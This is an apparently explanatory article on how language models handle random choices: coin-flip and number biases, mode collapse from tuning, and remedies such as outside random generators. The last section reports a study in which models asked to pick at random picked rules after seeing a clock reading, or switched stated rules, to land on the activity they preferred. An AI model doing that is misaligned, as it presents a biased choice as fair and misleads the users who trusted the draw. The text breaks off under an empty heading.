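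The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. They must also tell users about any options for changing those factors. The largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Act doesn't require a music player's shuffle to make every order equally likely.

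## Do language models pick at random or the way people do?

British rules require a virtual coin in an online gambling game to land heads half the time. No such rule covers a chatbot asked to flip a coin, and most of the language models that researchers have tested would break it. Like people, they often produce too many heads, switch too often between heads and tails, and choose seven too often when picking numbers. Some researchers conclude that the models reproduce human biases, but the models also differ from people in ways that affect how they can be used.

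### Coin flips

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models to flip a fair coin and compared the results with earlier experiments on people. When people make up a series of flips, about 80% start with heads. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered heads 81% of the time and GPT-4 89%, while Gemma and two versions of Llama never answered tails.

The models also wrote out series of 20 coin flips, which the researchers cut into overlapping stretches of eight. Over the seven steps in a stretch, a fair coin switches between heads and tails 3.5 times on average. People switch about 60% of the time, or 4.2 times per stretch. Most models averaged about five switches, even at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often alternated on every flip. In follow-up tests, 97% of Llama 3's series began HTHH, compared with about 6% for a fair coin.

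Too much switching makes a series predictable. To measure this, Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a statistical model to give the probability of heads on the eighth flip from the previous seven, and averaged the squared error. For a fair coin the best possible guess is always 0.5, so the error is 0.5² = 0.25. If a series switches 60% of the time, the best guess for a switch is 0.6, and the average error is

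$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

This is roughly the figure for series that people make up, so those series are only slightly easier to predict than coin flips. Most of the models were considerably easier to predict, and a small version of Llama 3 had an error of about 0.15.

GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, did better than its successor GPT-4. It produced some long runs, and at high temperatures it was about as hard to predict as people. But 78% of its replies at a temperature of 1 contained too few flips to use, so this result comes from a minority of its answers. Newer models weren't always worse. The small version of Llama 3.1 had an error of 0.248, which is closer to a fair coin than people get.

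### Why people choose 7

In 1976, Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported asking 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Together with three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, of which 28.4% were 7. If people chose evenly among the ten digits, 7 would make up 10% of answers.

Cultural associations, such as the seven days of the week, may partly explain why people choose 7, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the number's popularity depends on the alternatives. *Catch-up service*, an online article about the research, describes a follow-up in which people chose a number between 6 and 15, and only 17% chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous. The numbers 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is in the middle, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of three, which leaves only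 7. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive and cultural explanations.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) looked for similar habits in six language models, using 75,600 separate requests for a random number in seven languages and at six temperatures. The models usually chose 3 or 4 from the range 1 to 5, and 5 or 7 from 1 to 10. Three of them chose 7 from 1 to 10 about 80% of the time. From 1 to 100, the models often chose 37, 47 or 73.

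DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gave somewhat more varied numbers than the other models, but its methods were often flawed. In one case, its method was to imagine seven coin flips, read them as a binary number from 0 to 127, then add 1 to results up to 99 and subtract 28 from larger ones. Even with real coins, this would make the numbers from 72 to 99 twice as likely as the rest, because each can come from two results.

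Coronado-Blázquez concludes that language models reproduce human biases. However, 100 requests per combination of settings are too few to measure the probability of each number from 1 to 100, or to show how closely those probabilities resemble human choices.

### Calculating the probabilities exactly

Ansari avoided this problem in October 2026 by calculating the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. This is possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the software can read the probability of every possible next token.

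Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and the first digit is 1 with probability 0.3. After the 1, the model writes a 7 with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.02. After 17, it stops with probability 0.95. The probability that it answers 17 is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.171, and the probability that it answers 1 is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. Without the chance of stopping, the calculation would give the answer 1 a probability of 0.3, because it would include every answer that begins with 1.

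A number can also have more than one spelling, since models treat "17" with and without a space in front as different tokens. Ansari therefore added up both spellings:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v) \times P(\text{stop} \mid v)$$

Here *v* is a spelling of the number *n*, and *P*(*v*) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Models sometimes begin with a word such as "Sure" instead of a number, so the last step is to divide each result by the total for all valid numbers. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 real answers from one model. The most common number came up 58.7% of the time, compared with the calculated 57.9%.

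The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that were further trained to follow instructions. In all fifteen pairs that gave usable answers, the instruction-tuned version was further from uniform for the range 1 to 30. The table shows five of these pairs. The largest possible total variation distance for 30 numbers is 0.967, which occurs when a model always gives the same answer.

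| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |

The base version of OLMo 2 is close to a fair draw. Its most likely number has a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if every number were equally likely. The tuned version of Gemma 3 picks the number 17 more than 99.9% of the time.

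Tuning doesn't consistently favour 17, the number people often single out when they discuss randomness in language models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3 1.7B it fell from 18% to 0.04%, while the probability of 15 rose to 99%. Tuning concentrates the probability on a few numbers, but those numbers differ from model to model.

The base and tuned models got different prompts. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so Ansari showed them two examples of a request and an answer. For the tuned models, Ansari started the reply with "Answer:". All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were in English. Larger commercial models may behave differently, although GPT-4o's tendency to answer 42 suggests they have a similar problem.

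### Where models and people agree

The next table compares Ansari's results with Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of human choices.

| Type of number | People, according to Kubovy and Psotka | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last in the range | Avoided | 30–60% as likely as other numbers | Almost never chosen |
| Even numbers | Avoided | Slightly less likely than odd ones, mainly for 1 to 100 | About half as likely as odd ones for 1 to 100, inconsistent for shorter ranges |
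| Middle of the range | Avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided, except slightly for 1 to 100 |
| Multiples of 10 | Not part of the explanation | About as likely as other numbers | Almost never chosen for 1 to 100 |

The clearest agreement is that base models choose the ends of the range less often than other numbers, and tuned models hardly ever choose them. But when Jang and colleagues tested five other families of tuned models on the range 1 to 100, one family chose 1 most often.

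Measuring the preference for odd numbers takes more care. Nearly all tuned models choose 3 from the range 1 to 5, so counting odd answers there would mostly measure the preference for 3. Avoiding multiples of 10, which are all even, also raises the share of odd answers. Ansari therefore left out each model's favourite number, the multiples of five and the ends of the range. For 1 to 100, odd numbers were still more likely than even ones in 27 of 33 tests of tuned models. For 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, the count was 21 of 33, which could easily be chance.

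Tuned models avoid round numbers, and this may be another way they resemble people. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by a YouTube channel, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100, though people who volunteer for an online survey about random numbers may not be typical. Ansari, by contrast, treats the avoidance as a difference between models and people. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't account for it, but they worked with ranges of ten numbers, which contain at most one multiple of 10.

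Models and people also both favour 7 when choosing from ten numbers. In Ansari's tests with 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models and 11 of 16 tests of base models. Tuned models agree less with each other on longer ranges. Their most common favourite was 14 for 1 to 20 and 42 for 1 to 100, but each was the favourite in fewer than 40% of the tests for its range. Kubovy and Psotka's respondents often chose numbers containing a 7 from higher ranges, such as 27 from the twenties.

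### One long answer or many short ones

A person who has just said 7 will probably say something else next time. Language models can do the same only if they can see their earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues' 11 models did very badly when asked for one number at a time, but the researchers also asked them for 1,000 numbers in one answer. They used 15 probability distributions, ranging from a coin with a 70% chance of heads to distributions that occasionally produce extreme values.

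The models did better in the long answers than in the separate requests. In the long answers, the typical model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best passed on six. In the separate requests, only one model passed on any distribution, and it passed on just one. When the task was to pick numbers evenly from the range 0 to 1, the models' numbers would have had to move by about 0.01 on average to match the right distribution in the long answers, and by about 0.15 in the separate requests. For a model that always answered 0.5, the average would be 0.25.

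Zhao and colleagues think models do better in long answers because they can correct an imbalance as they go. People who make up coin flips balance heads and tails in much the same way. But numbers corrected this way are not independent, and the tests ignored the order of the numbers, so they didn't check for independence.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models with separate requests. Its 448 tasks include sampling from a named distribution, predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers, and shuffling a short list. For each task, the researchers collected 100 answers and compared them with 10,000 correct samples. Their test calculates the share of each set that falls at or below each possible value, and the largest gap between the two shares decides the result.

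The test is lenient. With 100 answers, a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points, so a model asked to flip a fair coin could answer heads 70 times and still pass. Even so, no model passed on more than a third of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |

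The last two were much more capable than GPT-4o in most other ways, so general ability doesn't seem to improve randomness. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the time. Its individual answers were plausible, but they varied too little.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling task, although the lists had at most five items and the test measured only which item came first. DeepSeek V3.2 passed 37% of these tasks.

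Abaskohi and colleagues write that instruction tuning slightly improved the scores of three small models, which seems to conflict with Ansari's results. But judging by their scores for each type of task, two of the three got worse. On the text and programming tasks, Qwen 3.5 2B passed 16.6% before tuning and 13.3% after, and Llama 3.2 1B fell from 11.3% to 6.5%. Only Ministral 3B improved, by about one percentage point.

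### A coin that depends on the language

In June 2026, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues reported asking seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages (*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*). The models can also process images, but this task used only text. In 50 tosses, a fair coin has about a 97% chance of giving between 36% and 64% heads.

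Many of the results fell outside that range, and some models favoured different sides in different languages. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 32% heads in English and 74% in Chinese. Grok 4 Fast gave 34% in English and 72% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually heads in French. GPT-5.1 gave 84% heads in English but a near-even 54% in Chinese.

Coronado-Blázquez had found a similar effect with numbers. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 every time in English, but only 34% of the time in Japanese. The models could be reflecting real differences between speakers of different languages, for instance if the preference for 7 is partly cultural, but neither study tested this with people. It is hard to think of a cultural reason for French speakers to prefer heads and Spanish speakers tails, so the reversals in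 the coin tosses look more like quirks of the models.

### When human habits are useful

Some tasks call for human-like choices. A game character that guesses numbers should sometimes guess 7 if it is meant to seem human. If two players have to name the same number without talking, a model that picks the number people usually choose will be a better partner than one that draws at random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg list cooperative games and realistic material for psychology experiments as cases where human biases are desirable.

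Researchers also use language models to stand in for people in surveys and experiments. This requires models to give each answer about as often as people do, which is harder than matching people's most common answer. If 1,000 people chose a number between 0 and 9, about 284 would choose 7. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 in 97% of separate requests, so about 970 of 1,000 simulated people would choose 7. A researcher would learn which number is most popular, but would greatly overestimate its popularity and learn almost nothing about the people who choose other numbers.

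### When they do harm

A four-digit PIN protects an account only if a thief can't guess it. Zheng and colleagues asked each model for a random PIN 50 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving the same one. They report that most other models were almost perfectly random, with scores of up to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that all 10,000 PINs are equally common. But with only 50 answers, their formula can't give a score above 0.42, even if every answer is different. The other models may well have produced varied PINs, but the experiment was far too small to show that those PINs were hard to guess.

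When two people ask a chatbot to settle a dispute with a coin toss, a bias towards heads may favour whoever calls. Suppose people call heads 80% of the time, which is how often they start made-up series of tosses with heads, and the model answers heads 85% of the time, as GPT-4o did. The caller then wins 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time. An equally strong bias towards tails would favour the other person, so the harm to the person who doesn't call comes from the model sharing the human habit of choosing heads.

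Models also show bias when choosing among more than two options. When Zheng and colleagues offered four blank options labelled A to D, most models favoured C. Zhao and colleagues asked six models each to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A, so a student who knew no medicine could pass some exams by always choosing C.

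When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, Llama 3.1 switched between the two 80% of the time. In a real trial, a doctor who noticed the pattern could usually guess the next assignment. The doctor could then delay enrolling a sicker patient until the next assignment was likely to be treatment, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

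Predictability is also a disadvantage against an opponent. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had models play a game in which each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. The players race one horse each per round, the faster horse wins, and no horse can race twice. Someone who always races their horses from slowest to fastest loses six of the seven rounds to an opponent who answers each horse with one that is slightly faster and uses their own slowest horse against the fastest. If one player chooses at random, however, the horses meet in random pairs whatever the other player does, so neither player can gain an advantage.

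Yang gave the models a randomly chosen horse in each round, so they only had to decide whether to use it. Two weaker models mostly ignored it, even when the prompt explained that random choice was the best strategy. Three stronger ones, including GPT-4.1, used it more after that explanation, but went back to planned moves against weaker opponents, whose patterns they could exploit. A human player in a small side experiment also started with clever plans, kept losing, and then broke even by using prime numbers to randomise. The models were from 2025 and each pair played only ten games, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that deciding when to choose randomly is a separate skill from producing random choices.

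### How human-like are the models?

Researchers usually ask many people once each but one model many times, and comparisons between models and people have to account for this. The 28.4% of people who choose 7 are different people from those who choose 3 or 8. Nobody knows how often one person would say 7 if asked 1,000 times with no memory of being asked before. A tuned model that nearly always says 7 might match one person asked this way, but it doesn't match the spread of answers from a group.

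Base models choose numbers more like a crowd of people than tuned models do. If 28.4% of people choose 7, the total variation distance between people's choices and a uniform distribution is at least 0.184, and exactly that if the rest spread their choices evenly. In Ansari's tests with ten numbers, the typical distance was 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones. The most common pick is usually the same for both kinds of model as for people, but tuning makes the models choose it far more often.

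Models also respond to changes that would hardly affect a person. When Llama 3 wrote its coin flips with spaces between the letters, it switched between heads and tails 65% of the time, slightly more than people do. Without the spaces, it switched only 38% of the time, producing runs that were too long. Wording affects people too. They start with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% when they mention tails first. Qwen shifted in the opposite direction, starting with heads 47% of the time when the instructions mentioned heads first and 91% when they mentioned tails first.

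Language models share some human habits when picking at random, such as avoiding the ends of a range, but "human-like" is misleading as a general description. Someone who expects a model to make human mistakes will often guess its most common answer correctly, but will underestimate how often it repeats that answer and how easily a change of language or format can alter it. A tuned model choosing on its own is usually too repetitive to stand in for a fair coin or a group of people.

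## Can temperature or prompting make a model random?

Jang and colleagues found that neither raising GPT-4o's temperature nor rewording the request made its separate answers follow the right probabilities. Both changes are obvious remedies when a language model keeps giving the same "random" answer.

In one test, researchers asked the model to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 requests at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. They also asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model always answered 1, so it avoided the excluded numbers but never gave 5. In each of the six tests that called for more than one answer, a single answer made up at least 94% of the replies.

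This is mode collapse, a model's concentration on one or a few outputs where many would be acceptable.

### What narrows the answers

Instruction tuning is the main suspected cause of models' failure to answer randomly. The developer of the OLMo 2 models has released versions from each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure how far each version's answers were from five target distributions.

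| Training stage | What the model learns from | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | 0.321 |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that software can check | 0.442 |

Further training on code and other text did not do the same damage to Qwen2.5. The version trained this way had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. Jang and colleagues also calculated how instruction tuning had changed the model's internal numbers and applied only part of that change to the base model. The more of the change they applied, the further the answers moved from the target.

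The people who rate answers during training may be partly responsible. Companies often ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model was more likely to write it. The more predictable answers may have been clearer, so this doesn't prove that raters like familiarity for its own sake.

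Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose several answers are equally good, and a base model gives answer *y* a probability of *p*(*y*). According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's probability for *y* will be proportional to

$$p(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here α is the extra reward raters give typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. Suppose the base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, γ is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 11 times 0.4⁶, the trained model tells the first joke 92% of the time.

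Each rater in this example slightly prefers the more familiar answer, but none of them wants to hear the same joke every time. Training then shifts the output towards what people expect, though nobody decided that it should.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar preference when they asked people to compare short poems by a base model and two tuned versions of it. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but people tended to prefer pleasant poems, and originality had almost no relation to preference.

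Raters' preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety, because much of it happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of a model's poems at each stage of training, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples, and then to 10.8% after preference training. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can also make answers too varied, depending on the model and the data.

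Scoring answers one at a time is another likely cause. If raters give 7 a score of 0.6 and every other number from 1 to 10 a score of 0.5, a model that always answers 7 averages 0.6, while one that picks fairly averages 0.51. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, so that training can reward the right mix. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other remedies, such as keeping rare but good answers in the training data and rewarding novelty. These aim for variety, which is easier to achieve than exact probabilities.

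### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

In the test with A at 70% and B at 30%, GPT-4o's score for A was 14.75 nats higher than its score for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1. Without the instruction to answer A 70% of the time, the gap was only 6.5 nats, so asking for a random answer had made the model less random.

For a 70/30 split, A should be only 7/3 times as likely as B, which corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.847 nats. Temperature divides the gap, so the right setting is

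$$T = \frac{14.75}{0.847} \approx 17.4$$

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. At that temperature, B would still come up only about once in 1,600 answers.

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can set any temperature, but a very high one also makes nonsense likely. Suppose the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a score 30 nats below A's. At a temperature of 1, an irrelevant token would come up about once in 100 million answers. At 17.4, each would be about 18% as likely as A, and there are so many of them that fewer than one answer in 10,000 would be A or B.

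Software could block every token except A and B, but the right temperature would still depend on the prompt. The same calculation gives a temperature of about 7 for a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, and at least 56 for one of the five-way targets. Anyone who measured the gap for each prompt might as well set the probabilities directly.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models at temperatures of up to 10. The answers still failed statistical tests and were often not in the required format. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Gu and colleagues point out that a model may already have chosen a number while reasoning. Raising the temperature for the final answer would then be too late to change that choice.

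### Ten ways to ask

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ten kinds of prompt for the same five targets.

| What the prompt does | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Asks plainly for one answer | 0.52 |
| Warns about mode collapse and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Describes the results so far as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Gives 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
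| Apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Gives a method for turning a random number into an answer | 0.48 |
| Tells the model how far off its results have been | 0.47 |
| Asks the model to imagine a draw step by step | 0.43 |
| Asks for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities and leaves the draw to other software | 0.03 |

The first eight prompts call for a single answer, and all of them fail. The prompt that gives a method for turning a random number into an answer shows why instructions don't help. For the 70/30 target, the model had to think of a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Every number the model wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

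The last two prompts ask the model to describe the distribution, which it does well. But a list of 20 answers is not equivalent to 20 random draws. When Jang and colleagues asked for ten lists of numbers from 1 to 5, each number appeared exactly 40 times among the 200 answers. Fair draws would be that even less than once in 25,000 tries. The order was also nearly the same in every list, and the lists of coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. Someone who always used the first item in a list would get no more randomness than by asking for a single answer.

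These lists resemble what people think chance looks like. West and Potts found the same pattern when they asked models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. The tuned models' lists most often contained no repeats, which happens in only about one in 650 fair lists. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, as fair lists do.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Jang and colleagues tested five more, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on five targets each. The lists were always within 0.05 of the target, but single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of the 25 tests. Some models have improved more than others. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer only 11% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number in all 200 requests.

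### Simulating a survey

Describing a distribution is enough when a researcher wants to estimate what a population thinks. The usual method is to describe an imaginary person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer, and combine the answers of many such people. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 five-option questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They used 100 descriptions, each giving a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party.

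The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46. A further test used 100 combinations of imaginary person and question, and repeated each one 50 times. In 57 of them, the answer never changed. A real person might be just as consistent, but each description fits many people, who don't all agree. Choosing descriptions to match the people who had actually answered each question didn't help.

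Asking the model once for the percentage of the public that would give each answer cut the distance to 0.22. This did better even on the 25 questions where the estimates were least accurate. But the estimates depend on what the model learned in training, and nobody can check them for a group that has never been surveyed.

For simulations that need a separate answer for each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues used software to randomly vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it only about 15% as much. The extra variation came from the software that chose the prompts, so the model itself was no more random than before.

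### Randomness from a string of characters

To toss a coin, a model has to make an actual draw rather than describe one. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) ask the model to write a random string of characters and calculate its answer from it. For example, the model can add up the characters' numerical codes and answer heads if the total is even.

This works because small amounts of randomness add up. Suppose each code has a 60% chance of being odd, independently of the others. With one character, the answer would be tails 60% of the time. With two, the total is even if both codes are odd or both are even, so the answer would be heads 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. With five, it would be tails 50.016% of the time. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a method that relied on one short number, so a bias in that number affected the answer directly.

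Misaki and Akiba tested five models on five kinds of choice. The string reduced the error by 51% to 99% in 24 of the 25 cases. In the other case, QwQ-32B was choosing between two equally likely options and was already accurate without the string.

The string has to vary, though. A model that writes the same string every time will always give the same answer, and this would normally happen at a temperature of 0. When Gu and colleagues asked models to make up a seed and work through a pseudorandom generator's calculations from it, the models chose some seeds more often than others, and their results were again biased.

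### Using an outside random source

Taking the random number from outside the model is more reliable. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for one of seven colours. If the number is 0.639, multiplying it by seven gives about 4.47, so the answer is the fifth colour on the list. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test of this kind, but smaller ones failed.

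A model that can run code can call a random number generator, but the results may still not be random. Gemini models wrote suitable code but kept getting the same results, and Gu and colleagues think this was because each run started with the same seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Requests made at almost the same moment could also produce some numbers more often than others. Gu and colleagues recommend a generator that keeps its state between requests instead of restarting each time.

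A random number helps only if the model uses it properly. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models playing a competitive game could request a random number before each move. They chose whether to request one, how to turn it into a move and whether to follow the result, so their usual habits could still affect the outcome.

The safest approach is to have the model list the options and their probabilities, then have ordinary software make the draw. The last of the ten prompts worked this way, and its average distance of 0.03 is about what chance alone would produce in 200 draws. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that uses requiring statistical guarantees need outside tools.

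### Stories and coin tosses need different defaults

Someone who asks for a story wants a good one, or several good ones that differ. They don't need every possible story to be equally likely. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote three stories from the opening words "Without a goodbye", and all three began with a woman called Elara disappearing.

One proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several responses along with the probability of each. People rated how different the two responses in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

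| | Separate requests | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on questions with many valid answers and found that also asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking only for all the answers, or slightly worse.

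*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines lists with an outside random source. The model first decides which choices will shape a story, such as its setting and main character. It then lists options for the first choice, software picks one at random, and the model lists options for the next choice that fit the one picked. With ten options for each of three choices, there are 1,000 possible plans. In a test with 256 responses to each open-ended chat request, Claude Opus 4.8's responses were 7.1 times as varied with this method as with ordinary requests. The method increases variety even at a temperature of 0, because the software makes the random choices.

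More variety can lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of list reduced the quality scores of creative writing, though less for larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first avoided the loss. Geng and colleagues counted only responses that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary ones, so their result shows that the method produces many good, varied responses, but not that every response is good. Using a base model to get variety lowers quality more. In the poetry contests, its poems were the most original but typically ranked near the bottom in people's preferences.

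For creative work, a sensible default is to give one good answer, or a varied list when someone wants ideas. A person who asks for one story won't notice that others are getting nearly the same one. A company that wants to avoid this repetition can have software choose parts of each story's plan at random.

A random draw involves no such trade-off, because no outcome is better written than another. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the probabilities were equal, an attacker who targeted the least often inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

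Switching to a base model would not be enough to make the output random. West and Potts had models play rock paper scissors against a program that knew their probabilities for each move. A player who chose at random would have broken even. A tuned version of Llama 3.1 won 17% of rounds and lost 67%, while the base version won 34% and lost 49%.

An AI assistant should therefore pass every request for a random draw to an outside generator by default. It should also use a low temperature, because variation in how the model reports the generator's result can only add mistakes.

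## Is a model honest when it says it chose at random?

Friends who can't agree on which of two things to do tomorrow might ask a chatbot to pick one at random. If it replies "Random pick: the museum", they will assume that the other option had an equal chance. A biased draw would still be random in a weaker sense, but people who want a tie broken are asking for equal odds.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such picks favour the activities the model itself rates highly. They listed 100 things friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from visiting an art museum to hunting bears, all legal for adults in California. Each model rated how much it liked each activity on a scale from 0 to 100, repeating each rating 20 times. Then, in new conversations, the researchers described a group split between two of the activities and asked the model to pick one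 completely at random. They did this with 10,000 pairs, so each activity came up about 200 times.

The models did this in three ways: without tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a tool that flipped a fair coin. For each, the researchers calculated the correlation between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it. A fair process would give a correlation of about 0.

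| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin-flip tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without tools, all four models favoured activities they had rated highly. The coin-flip tool practically removed this bias, and even GPT-5.5's remaining bias of 0.14 is small enough to be due to chance. The clock reduced it much less, except in Claude Opus 4.8, which then leaned slightly towards activities it had rated lower.

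These figures come from high reasoning settings. The two Claude models also have a maximum setting, and neither showed any bias there. More reasoning also reduced the bias in GPT-5.5. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models may be aiming for a fair choice but need a lot of reasoning to correct for their biases.

A correlation of 0 between a model's choices and its ratings doesn't prove that it picks fairly. If it always picked the first option, its choices would be unrelated to its ratings but predictable. Position does affect some models. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from left, right, up, down and fire, the models seemed to prefer up. When up and down came first in the list, the models tended to choose left and right instead.

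### Choosing the rule after the draw

A model can use a clock to choose fairly between two options if it sets a rule before checking the time, such as an even last digit for the first option and an odd one for the second. GPT-5.5 checked the clock in every reply, but it often chose the rule only after seeing the time, which let it pick a rule that selected the activity it had rated higher.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one conversation it decided that an even number meant the first option, and the result was the mountain. In another, that rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, so the model used a different rule that gave the mountain again.

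Any one of these rules is fair. The bias comes from being able to choose among them. Suppose a model considers *k* rules, each of which independently has a 50% chance of giving the option it prefers. It can get that option unless every rule points the other way, so the chance is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

With two rules, the preferred option wins 75% of the time, and with three, 87.5%. This is best-of-k selection again, but the model selects among readings of one number instead of among several draws. A time such as 1780522734.846206 can be read in many ways, including by whether the last digit, the first decimal digit, or the sum of all the digits is even.

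Committing to a rule before the draw prevents the model from reinterpreting the result, because each outcome then has only one meaning. Morgan and Rubin likewise ask experimenters who redraw their treatment groups to set their rule in advance. The coin-flip tool probably worked better than the clock because it comes with a conventional rule, heads for the first option and tails for the second, which leaves less room for reinterpretation.

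A model can easily break a commitment that nobody else can see. Models occasionally stated a rule in their reasoning, then changed it when the clock reading picked the option they had rated lower. It is safer for the model to tell the user the rule before it calls the tool, or for the software to apply the rule itself.

### Counting the biased picks

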